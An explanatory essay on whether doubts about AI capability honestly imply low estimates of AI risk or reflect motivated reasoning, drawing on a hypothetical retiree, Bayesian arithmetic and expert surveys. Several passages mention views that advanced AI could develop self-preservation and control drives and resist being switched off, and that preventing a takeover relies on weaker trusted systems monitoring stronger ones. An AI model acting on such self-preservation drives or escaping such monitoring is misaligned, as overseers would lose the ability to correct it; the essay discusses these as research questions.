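# Why doubts about AI capability go with low estimates of AI risk: coherent belief or motivated reasoning

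## Two explanations for one pattern

People who expect little from artificial intelligence (AI) often also rate its dangers as low. Most of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The danger at issue is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. One explanation for the pattern is coherent belief. AI that never becomes powerful cannot cause the catastrophes that powerful AI might, so anyone who doubts that AI will become powerful ought to doubt those catastrophes too. A less flattering explanation is motivated reasoning, in which people doubt that AI will become powerful because they do not want to believe in the catastrophe.

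*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, defines "AI risk skepticism" as doubt about the ways AGI might do harm, or the belief that its risks are unfounded. That definition covers both people who expect AGI and think it will be harmless and people who do not expect it at all. The puzzle here is about people who do not expect AGI, or not for a very long time.

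### One person, two histories

Joan, a hypothetical retired civil engineer, says that AGI is about a century away and that a catastrophe caused by AI is very unlikely. When pressed for numbers, she gives a 10% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 and a 1% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by then.

She may have reached those numbers honestly. For forty years Joan heard vendors promise software that would run a building site, while foremen went on running it. She has read that an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but she expects computers to be good at that sort of thing and not at working out which subcontractor is lying about a delivery date. So she came to think AGI was far off, and she had thought so for years when her grandson asked her whether AI might wipe out humanity. She had no stake in the answer. She said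 the chance was small, because she reasoned that it would take a machine far more capable than any she expected this century. If he had persuaded her that AGI was ten years away, she would have started to worry.

Alternatively, Joan's reasoning may start with her grandson's question, which upsets her. Her savings are in technology shares and her daughter has just joined an AI company, so she badly wants the answer to be no. She looks for a reason to believe that it is, and settles on her forty years of experience with vendors. She doesn't look for times when a machine did what the foremen had sworn it never would. She arrives at the same figures as before, 10% and 1%.

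Joan believes what she says in this version too. The psychologist Kunda (1990) argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* that people draw the conclusion they want only if they can assemble a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The wish distorts their search for that case by affecting which memories come up and which rules of thumb seem to apply. Because people do not notice the distortion, they keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows from earlier psychologists. Joan would feel in either history that she had simply looked at the facts.

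### The terms

Joan's 10% is a capability forecast, a person's probability that AI reaches a stated level of ability by a stated date. Her 1% is a risk estimate, a person's overall probability that AI causes a stated catastrophe by a stated date. The two are linked by the conditional risk, the probability of that catastrophe if AI reaches the stated level. People seldom state this number unless asked. Joan puts the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AGI arrives by then. Her figures are consistent because she sees no such danger from anything short of AGI, and 10% of 10% is 1%.

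A person's probabilities are coherent when they fit together in this way, following the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives an example of someone who is incoherent because she is 75% confident that a claim is true and 30% confident that it is false. She should be willing to pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she spends $105 and collects $100 whatever happens. Joan would be in the same position if she thought there was a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by 2100 and a 75% chance that it would not. A less obvious mistake would be to put the chance of AGI arriving at 10% and the chance of a catastrophe caused by AGI at 20%.

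Coherence places few limits on the probabilities a person starts with. Joan's neighbour, who gives AGI by 2100 a 90% chance and catastrophe a 9% chance, is as coherent as she is. Some philosophers who study degrees of belief accept any coherent set of starting probabilities, while others also require them to be free from bias.

In motivated reasoning, what a person wants to be true shapes their conclusion, alongside the evidence. For example, a coffee drinker hears that coffee is unhealthy and promptly finds fault with the study. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes the goal of being right from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion, and reserves the term for cases like this, in which the wish for the conclusion is stronger. Joan, with her technology shares, is an example of a special case called motivated dismissal. She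 doubts AI capability because the doubt supports a low risk estimate that she wants to hold.

Some motives for belittling AI work differently. In *why smart people make weak arguments*, May describes intellectuals and creative workers who are anxious about their status, angry at the technology industry, and ready to use any argument against AI. If the description is accurate, their reasoning about capability is motivated, but by a wish to condemn AI. They would have no particular reason to want a low risk estimate and might welcome a high one.

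The last term is asymmetric updating, which means changing a belief more in response to welcome evidence than to unwelcome evidence of equal strength. Suppose Joan thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is coming this century. News that is twice as likely if AGI is coming as if it is not should raise her estimate to about 18%, and news that is twice as likely if AGI is not coming should lower it to about 5%. If she drops to 5% on the welcome news but rises only to 11% on the unwelcome news, she is updating asymmetrically.

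### Why the correlation cannot choose between them

The pattern alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Critics of sceptics say that doubt about capability conveniently supports complacency about risk, while defenders reply that a low estimate of risk follows logically from that doubt. Both observations are correct, and both would hold whether the sceptics' reasoning was motivated or not.

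Jack Zlotnick, a CIA analyst who took part in the agency's research on probability, stated the rule that applies. Evidence is diagnostic, according to Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, when the chances of its appearing differ depending on which hypothesis is true. The measure of this is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. It enters a short formula:

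revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In Zlotnick's example, a report says that foreign troops have moved to a border. If the movement is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2 and the odds of war double. A ratio of 1 does not change the odds. The philosopher Ian Hacking turned the same idea into a "law of likelihood". As *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it, data support one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds 1. Hacking later doubted that a ratio of a given size means the same thing in every application, which is one more reason not to read much into a ratio close to 1.

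Suppose an observer knows that Joan thinks AGI is a century away, and the observer considers the two histories equally likely. The observer then learns that she also rates catastrophe as very unlikely. Of a hundred people who reason honestly from a distant AGI, perhaps 95 end up with a low risk estimate, while the other five worry about weaker systems. Of a hundred people who adopted a distant AGI in order to keep a low risk estimate, perhaps 98 have one. The ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.98, or about 0.97, so the observer's confidence in the honest history falls from 50% to a little over 49%. These percentages are made up, but other plausible ones would also barely change the observer's confidence, because both explanations predict a low risk estimate.

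Questioning more people does not help either. Small departures of the likelihood ratio from 1 add up over a large sample, but they are useful only if their direction is known. Nobody knows whether honest or motivated doubters pair the two beliefs more reliably.

A strong correlation between capability views and risk views would still count against the idea that people form them separately, but it would not show what connects them. Richards Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, which the CIA published for its analysts in 1999, compares evidence of this kind to a fever. A high temperature is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause it.

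Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s. Kunda recounts how critics reviewed the experiments that supposedly demonstrated motivated reasoning and found that they could explain all of them without any motive. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions looked more plausible given what they already believed. Some theorists decided that the dispute could not be resolved, at least with the experiments then in use. Hutmacher and colleagues describe the difficulty as a continuing one, under the name "observational equivalence problem". People often already believe what they want to be true, so a bias towards what they want looks just like a bias towards what they believe. Kunda's remedy was to study how people reach a conclusion as well as which conclusion they reach.

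Asking Joan how she reached her view doesn't settle the question, for the same reason. In both histories, she will say that she thinks the risk is low because she thinks AGI is far away. In Heuer's chapter, an analyst considers a comparable case, with invented evidence, about whether Iraq will retaliate for the American bombing of its intelligence headquarters in 1993. The analyst gives no weight to Saddam Hussein's public statement, because he might promise to hold back and then strike, or threaten to strike and then hold back. Joan is sincere, but her answer also fits both explanations, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

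Heuer also tells analysts to list every reasonable hypothesis before weighing any of them, and there are more than two here. Joan may never have inferred either belief from the other. She may just have a general attitude toward the future of AI, in her case that it is harmless, and answer each question from that. If her probabilities were inconsistent, that would be evidence against careful inference, but it would not show wishful thinking, because she might only be answering by feel. More than one explanation can also be true at once. Hutmacher and colleagues think it plausible that wishes and prior beliefs usually both contribute to a biased judgment, and a person can hold a view for decent reasons and still take comfort in it.

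### What depends on the answer

How much a listener should learn from Joan depends on which history is true. Suppose that honest Joan would call AGI distant 80 times in 100 if it were distant, and 20 times in 100 if it were near. Her word has a likelihood ratio of 4, and a listener who began at even odds should go to 80%. A Joan who needs AGI to be distant might call it distant 90 times in 100 whether or not it is. Her ratio is 1, so the listener learns nothing about AI from her. Real cases will fall between these two. If Kunda is right that people must be able to build a presentable case for what they want to believe, even a motivated sceptic would give way once the contrary evidence became strong enough, so her testimony keeps some value.

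Even when Joan is honest, listeners can easily miss that her 1% mostly reflects when she expects AGI. Someone with good grounds for expecting AGI soon should instead ask for her estimate of the risk conditional on AGI, which is 10% and not reassuring. Similarly, if a hundred experts call the risk low because they think AGI is far off, their agreement is evidence about timing but hardly any evidence about safety.

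The two explanations also differ in what they imply when AI improves. If Joan's risk estimate rests on her capability forecast, then evidence that raises the forecast from 10% to 80% should raise the risk estimate from 1% to 8%, provided her conditional risk stays the same. If she doubted capability because she wanted a low risk estimate, the same evidence may only lead her to find another reason for it, such as that AGI will come but will do as it is told. Anyone who hopes to change minds about risk by demonstrating what AI can do is assuming that people's risk estimates rest on their capability forecasts.

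A public quarrel in the autumn of 2026 concerned this kind of resistance. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Alexander (2026) reviewed the psychologist's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 and charged that each time Pinker had thought it implausible that AI would get much more intelligent. The example discussed in 2022 was a sum about trophies on a table, two plus one, which GPT-3 got wrong and GPT-4 later got right. By now, Alexander wrote, Pinker was "just being stubborn". Pinker's stated reason is that an intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Someone who held his view for that reason could watch each new model improve and conclude only that the mechanism had got better at certain problems, such as sums. The failed predictions count against the view, but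 they are weak evidence about why Pinker holds it, because a firm prior belief and a firm wish would both make a person slow to change their mind.

### How a belief arose and whether it is true

None of this settles whether Joan is right. AGI could be a century away even if she chose her evidence because she wants it to be, and it could arrive in 2029 even if her figures are correct and she reasoned without wishful thinking.

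In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for the habit of assuming that an opponent is wrong and then explaining how he came to be so silly. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, Lewis argues that we should check a belief as we would check a sum, by working through the figures rather than speculating about the wishes of whoever added them up. Psychology can explain a mistake once someone has found it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* invites this objection when it likens scepticism about AI safety to the scepticism about climate science that delayed policy. The comparison is persuasive only to a reader who already accepts that the danger is real. Showing that Joan's doubt grew out of a wish would remove a reason to take her word for it, but it would give no reason to think that AGI is near.

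Motives are also easy to allege. Some commentators accuse the people who warn about AI in the same way, saying that AI companies talk up extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get governments to shut out their competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies, among other things, that the leaders of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Whether or not the whole argument succeeds, this is the right kind of evidence, because such early warnings would be less likely if the accusation were true.

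Three tests of that kind apply to Joan. The first is whether she doubted AGI before or after she first met the argument about catastrophe, since a wish to escape the argument could have caused the doubt only if the doubt came later. The second is whether she changes her mind as much on unwelcome news about AI as on welcome news of equal strength. If she doesn't, a wish may be affecting how she uses evidence. The third is to ask her a conditional question, meaning one about how probable something is if some event happens, such as AGI arriving by 2035. Her answer shows how much of her low risk estimate remains when she can't rely on her doubt about AGI.

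## How closely capability views and risk views go together

People who doubt AI's capabilities do tend to give lower estimates of its risk, but the link is weaker than arguments about AI sceptics tend to assume. Measuring it properly requires asking the same people what AI will be able to do and how dangerous it will be, then reporting how their answers correlate. The larger surveys ask both questions but mostly report the answers separately, so much of the evidence comes from comparing groups.

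### Experts who think AGI is too far away

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* comes closest to directly measuring the link between capability views and risk views. Severin Field, who wrote it, emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. About 10% (111 people) replied, and two-thirds of them were academics. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists.

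Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Among them, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These percentages alone don't show whether the same people held both views. They add up to less than 100%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. But Field reports that the "too far away" belief is "highly correlated with other beliefs", and plots the relationships in an appendix.

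Some of that correlation comes from the wording. The statement combines a forecast with a judgment about risk, so anyone who agrees with it has already said they are not worried. Someone who thinks AGI is forty years away and terrifying should disagree. Respondents who agree both with this statement and that the risks are overstated have therefore partly answered the same question twice.

Another of the nine statements, that existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, is a cleaner measure of what people expect from AI, although a person could reject it and still expect AGI from methods that nobody has invented yet. Only 27% agreed with it. The average scores of the three main professional groups were:

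| Statement | AI safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The safety researchers fit the pattern by a wide margin. They expect the most from AI and are the least inclined to call its risks overstated. The comparison between academics and industry is mixed. People in industry are less likely than academics to say that AGI is too far away but more likely to say that the risks are overstated, which goes against the pattern. They are also slightly more doubtful about existing methods, which fits it. The industry group had at most about eighteen people, so these differences are weak evidence.

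Calling the risks "overstated" is also a weak proxy for a low risk estimate. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% agreed that the risks are overstated, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who puts the danger at 5% could consistently agree with both after hearing someone else put it at 99%.

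Field mainly finds that the experts' beliefs form two clusters. Experts in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. Those in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field's diagram of the strongest links includes only correlations of at least 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Five statements appear in the diagram, and none of them is about whether AGI is near or achievable. These experts seem to differ most over what advanced AI would be like if someone built it. That is a disagreement about conditional risk, and a person can take either side without any view on when AGI will arrive.

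Field asked when we *should* build AGI, with answers from "never" to "as fast as possible", and people in the "tool" cluster preferred shorter "timelines" in this sense. Most writing on AI uses "timelines" for the dates when people expect AGI, which this question didn't measure. Respondents who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the claim that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and those who wanted it never built gave 1.8. This is hardly surprising, since people who think AI is controllable have less reason to oppose building it.

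Knowledge of the arguments may matter too. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suspects much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already fear AI have more reason to read about AI safety.

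Field also tested whether reading could change people's views. Respondents rated the statements before and after reading one of four passages, assigned at random: the AI researcher Stuart Russell on how AI could come to pursue the wrong goals, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and very different passages produced similar reactions.

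Field takes this resistance as support for the idea that there are two robust worldviews, and adds that people may be defensive. The evidence is weak, because the 87 participants read for only a few minutes, and about 22 people per passage is too few to detect a modest effect. Some readers also rejected the forecast in their passage, and one complained that it extrapolated "naively from a graph". Someone who doesn't accept that AGI is coming has no reason to become more worried about it, whether the doubt is sincere or motivated. A better test would change only what people expect AI to be able to do, then measure whether their risk estimates changed too.

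### Thousands of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published so far, with answers from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that it would exist by 2047.

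These forecasts are now three years old. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the surveys, Grace (2025) said in October that results from a 2024 round were "coming soon".

The published comparisons between groups give the pattern some support. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others. They also gave a higher median probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, 10% against 5% for researchers educated in Europe or North America. This is consistent with people worrying more when they expect AGI sooner, but researchers from different regions differ in many other ways. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers online, so anyone can check whether the link also holds among individual respondents.

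Doubt that AI will ever become highly capable cannot explain every low estimate of its risk. In another question, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its long-run effect would be. Even under that assumption, 42% gave less than a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. Over the same period, the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. These changes conflict less than they seem to, because the risk question already assumed that the technology would come. A change in the expected date therefore gave nobody a reason to change their answer. Different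 researchers also took part in each round.

### Forecasters and the public

The clearest exception to the pattern is a survey in which the groups that expected faster AI progress were also more optimistic about its effects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports answers given in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions about world events. Asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. The share who thought that AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive was 69.8% among superforecasters, 57.5% among experts and 42.0% among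 the public.

This doesn't show that the pattern fails among individuals. Within each group, the people who expect the most from AI could still be the most worried, and experts as a whole could be less worried than the public because they are comfortable with technology. *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, a study of US attitudes, found that people who were more familiar with technology, more agreeable, less neurotic and less lonely tended to have a more favourable view of AI's large-scale impact.

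Someone can also be positive about the next 20 years and still give a high risk estimate. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Assuming that most of its panel comes to agree that AGI exists before 2100, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates fall after the 20 years end in 2046, so much of the panel's optimism may concern AI that falls short of AGI.

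### The four combinations

People can combine a high or low capability forecast with a high or low risk estimate, and there are examples of all four.

| | Low risk estimate | High risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| **High capability forecast** | Superforecasters, who give AGI an 80% chance before 2100 and mostly expect AI to do good | The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99% |
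| **Low capability forecast** | A respondent to Field's survey who, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, wrote "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" | A respondent to the same survey who thinks that neural networks can never produce AGI, but warns against using them where they are unsuitable, such as in direct control of a vehicle |

Yampolskiy's place in the table follows from his risk estimate alone. If he is 99% sure of the catastrophe, he can allow at most a 1% chance that AI never becomes able to cause it. A low estimate is less informative. Field cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun as putting the probability below 1%, but someone could hold that estimate because they doubt AGI will arrive or because they expect it and think it will be safe.

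The superforecasters are the strongest evidence that people can expect powerful AI and fear little from it. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues summarise, 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. The 80% figure for AGI comes from a different panel four years later, so it may not describe the same people as the 0.38% figure. Someone who held both estimates would put the risk of extinction given AGI at no more than about 0.5%.

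Some people expect AGI and still rate the danger as low, so a low risk estimate doesn't require doubting AGI. That weakens one argument for motivated dismissal, because a person who wanted a low estimate could get it by assuming that AGI will be safe, without explaining away each new model. Wishful thinking could still affect how dangerous people who expect AGI think it would be. Some may not have worked out a view at all. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* attributes the field's inaction less to confident beliefs that AGI is far off or safe than to an implicit sense that things will go well by default.

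The respondent who worries about vehicles doubts AGI but still expects trouble from systems that already exist, which we would not expect if people doubted AGI for comfort. Because that trouble is not an existential catastrophe, this person would probably give a low number in a survey that asked only about extinction, and would end up in the same cell as Joan. Whether people who doubt AGI look complacent therefore depends a good deal on which dangers the researcher asks about.

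### How a survey can create or hide the link

The choice of participants can produce a correlation by itself. Safety researchers made up about 9% of Field's sample, and most were recruited through the same fellowship that supported the survey. Even if views on whether AGI is too far away had no connection with views on whether the risks are overstated, both among safety researchers and among everyone else, combining the two groups would still produce a correlation of about 0.1, because the safety researchers score so low on both questions. A survey of safety researchers alone could instead hide a real correlation. Few people take up that work if they think AGI is a century off, so there would be hardly any long forecasts to compare with short ones.

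Who chooses to reply can also affect the correlation. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey, and suggests in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that such surveys attract people who are "keen to have their voices heard". People who expect little from AI and fear little from it have the least reason to reply. If they don't, the correlation shrinks, because it comes from them as well as from people who expect and fear a lot. Grace tried to limit such effects by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague. She also found that researchers who had barely thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median extinction risk as the whole sample, 5%. That is good evidence that worried volunteers did not produce the median, but it doesn't show how the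 survey's low response rate of 15% affected the correlation.

Vague terms usually weaken a correlation. When Grace and colleagues asked about machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*, the date for even odds moved from 2047 to 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. Risk is no better defined. As *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, human extinction or permanent disempowerment, depending on who gives the estimate. A standard formula gives the effect of such noise:

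observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences of opinion. If the true correlation is 0.6 and both measures have a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlation will be only 0.3. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, but sometimes they are related. For example, a person who takes "AGI" to mean a conscious machine from a film may dismiss both its arrival and its danger for that reason, which raises the measured correlation.

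A question about extinction risk can completely hide the link between capability views and risk views if it has no deadline or a distant one. One researcher might expect AGI in 2035 and another in 2085, while both think it would carry a 10% risk of extinction soon after it arrives. Asked for the chance that AI *ever* causes extinction, both would say 10%. Asked about extinction by 2050, the first would say nearly 10% and the second nearly zero. Two of the three extinction questions in the AI Impacts survey had no deadline, and the third allowed a hundred years, so many respondents with very different forecasts could have given the same answer.

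A very short deadline has a similar effect. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, included a question about which kinds of AI risk most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by centralisation of power and disinformation. None of these risks requires AGI, so Joan could share all three worries without changing her forecast.

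## What coherent belief predicts

Coherent belief predicts that people who doubt AGI will worry less about AI, and it also fixes how much less, once they have said how dangerous AGI would be. By 2100 AGI will either have arrived or not, and AI could cause a catastrophe in either case. The total chance of catastrophe is the sum of the chances of these two routes, a rule that mathematicians call the law of total probability:

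R = F × c + (1 − F) × d

R is the risk estimate, F is the capability forecast (here, for AGI by 2100), c is the conditional risk, and d is the probability of catastrophe if AGI doesn't arrive.

Joan and her neighbour both put c at 10% and d at zero, so Joan's forecast of 10% gives a risk estimate of 1%, and her neighbour's forecast of 90% gives an estimate of 9%. They agree about how dangerous AGI would be and differ only about how likely it is to arrive. A pollster who asked only for their risk estimates would wrongly conclude that the neighbour finds AI nine times as dangerous as Joan does.

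The gap narrows if people also fear weaker AI. Suppose Joan and her neighbour both thought that, without AGI, there was a 2% chance of someone using a specialised system to design a pandemic that ended civilisation. Joan's risk estimate would then be 2.8% and her neighbour's 9.2%, a ratio of just over three. Someone who thought weaker AI was exactly as dangerous as AGI would give the same risk estimate however likely they thought AGI was.

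### How steep the link should be

If d is zero, then R = F × c, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

log R = log F + log c

On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios cover equal distances, so going from 5% to 10% is as big a step as going from 40% to 80%. Suppose a researcher collects both numbers from many people and plots log R against log F. If people's views on c have nothing to do with their forecasts, the best-fitting line will have a slope of 1, meaning that people who give twice the forecast typically give twice the risk estimate. If people with high forecasts also tend to have a higher c, the line will be steeper:

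slope = 1 + slope of log c on log F

Joan's grandson, for example, gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks it would carry a 30% risk, so his risk estimate is 27%. His forecast is nine times Joan's, and his risk estimate is 27 times hers. On logarithmic axes, the line between Joan and her grandson has a slope of 1.5, because 9 to the power of 1.5 is 27.

A slope of 1 is compatible with a weak correlation, because the correlation also depends on how much people disagree about c, the conditional risk. Going from Joan's forecast of 10% to her neighbour's 90% multiplies the risk estimate by only nine. Conditional risk varies far more, from at most about 0.5% for someone who holds both of the superforecasters' median estimates to at least 99% for Yampolskiy, a ratio of about 200. If log c is twice as spread out as log F and unrelated to it, the correlation between log F and log R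 will be only 0.45, even if everyone is perfectly coherent. So the weak correlation in the surveys is not evidence against coherence.

The same arithmetic limits how far doubts about AGI can explain a low risk estimate. A sceptic might put the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% and say this is because AGI is too far away. If they share Joan's c of 10%, the chance of AGI by 2100 would have to be 0.1%. If they allow a 10% chance of AGI, c must be 0.1%, and most of the low estimate comes from confidence that AGI would be safe. Very low risk estimates nearly always require a low c as well as a low F.

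The measured slope would probably be too low. Careless or confused answers about F flatten the line, so if only half the variation in log F reflects real differences of opinion, a true slope of 1 will look like 0.5. Any d above zero flattens it further. People who answer "0%" drop out of the calculation because zero has no logarithm, and they are often the people whose reasoning is in dispute.

### Why people who expect AGI may also think it more dangerous

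People can have honest reasons for linking whether AGI will arrive to whether it would be dangerous, so a slope above 1 isn't necessarily a sign of bias. It might look like one because the questions are separate, and a person whose answers to both point the same way may seem to be answering from a general attitude. The simplest honest reason involves time.

People who give AGI a high chance of arriving by 2100 usually also expect it sooner, which leaves less time to learn how to make it safe. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds, would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. McAleese also guessed that each further year of safety research would lower that risk by about one percentage point. Progress might slow as researchers used up the easy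 ideas, or speed up as more people joined the field and it became clearer what kind of system they were trying to make safe. McAleese assumed that these effects would roughly cancel out, keeping the yearly reduction constant.

On that line, the risk is 30% for arrival in 2042 and 10% for arrival in 2062. Suppose the same line holds for AGI, and Joan thinks AGI would come in about 2062 if it came this century at all, while her grandson thinks it would come in about 2042. Joan's conditional risk would then be 10% and her grandson's 30%, the same figures they gave above. The slope between them would still be 1.5, even if they agreed about the danger of AGI in every possible year of arrival.

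*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the effect of safety research in more detail. It defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and assigns it a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens in a given month if it hasn't happened already. The monthly hazards add up to a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, if developers go at full speed, catastrophe is 75% likely during a takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves. That corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Safety research that halved the hazard throughout would lower the probability to 50%, and research that quartered it would lower the probability to 29%.

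Knowledge gained early also protects against every later, stronger model, so extra years before the takeoff could lower the hazard a lot. But nobody has measured how much a month of research lowers it, so two people with the same forecast can honestly disagree. People who think research is productive will see a bigger difference in hazard between early and late arrival.

Researchers also need time with each generation of systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if racing makes AI improve twice as fast, safety researchers have less time to work on systems at each level of capability. The paper adds that much safety research consists of evaluating risks, which is less useful if competition keeps a developer from stopping when the results are bad. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats AGI before 2030 as plausible, and concludes that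 developers need an "anytime" approach to safety, one they could put in place if AGI arrived soon. Methods that need another decade of basic research would not be ready in time.

Numerical estimates differ on how much the risk depends on when AGI arrives. One participant in *Forecasting thread* (2022), an online discussion, put the risk at 65% if AGI arrives before 2025 and 45% if it arrives after 2060. The figures shown for a 2022 question on the forecasting site Metaculus fall further, from 50% for arrival in the late 2020s to 15% for arrival after 2060, but they may be one user's forecast rather than the site's combined forecast.

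### Shared premises

A person's view of intelligence can also affect both numbers. According to Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), if each improvement in AI is difficult and expensive, AGI will take longer to arrive and will improve more slowly once it does. Slow improvement is probably safer, because the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor and train stronger ones, and these methods work less well if the stronger system is far more capable than any that people trust. Someone who thinks intelligence is hard to increase should therefore have a lower F and a lower c. If Joan believes that a machine can learn how a building site works only by spending years on building sites, she has a reason to think both that AGI is far off and that it couldn't outwit everyone in a weekend.

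The best evidence that people reason from shared premises comes from the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and critics discuss AI for two or three hours at a time. In *Why They Disagree* (2025, since revised), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed 491 episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, then compared optimists with pessimists. They also separated root disagreements from derivative ones, which would disappear if the speakers resolved a root disagreement.

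On existential risk, 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and effects. If disagreements had followed how often speakers used each kind of premise, the share would have been 28.6%. Another 25.7% were about forecasts, compared with an expected 10.7%. Disagreements about values were less common than expected, at 11.1% compared with 16.6%.

In one example, Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun, who thinks the risks are manageable, with Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. The two disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and Koçak and colleagues trace four further disagreements back to that one. Believing that progress will be gradual could lead a person to think both that AGI is less likely to arrive early and that it is less dangerous. Ten guests explicitly linked capability to risk, saying they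 were not worried about existential risk because they saw no credible near-term path to superintelligence.

This is good evidence about the arguments people give, but much weaker evidence about why they hold their views, because a guest who strongly wanted AI to be harmless would also offer causal claims and forecasts. The method may also make guests look more logical than they are. When a guest left out a premise, the language models filled it in on the assumption that the guest's reasoning was coherent, so the study can't test whether it was. The forecasts include predictions of every kind, so the 25.7% doesn't measure disagreement about capability alone.

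### Trusting the same people

Most people haven't worked out either number for themselves. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* makes this point about AGI forecasts and suggests that discussions of the probability of doom may have the same problem. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 readers of two online forums where people often discuss AI risk said whom they deferred to on timelines. Their most common answers were themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, followed by four other well-known writers on AI. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have preferred to say that they think for themselves.

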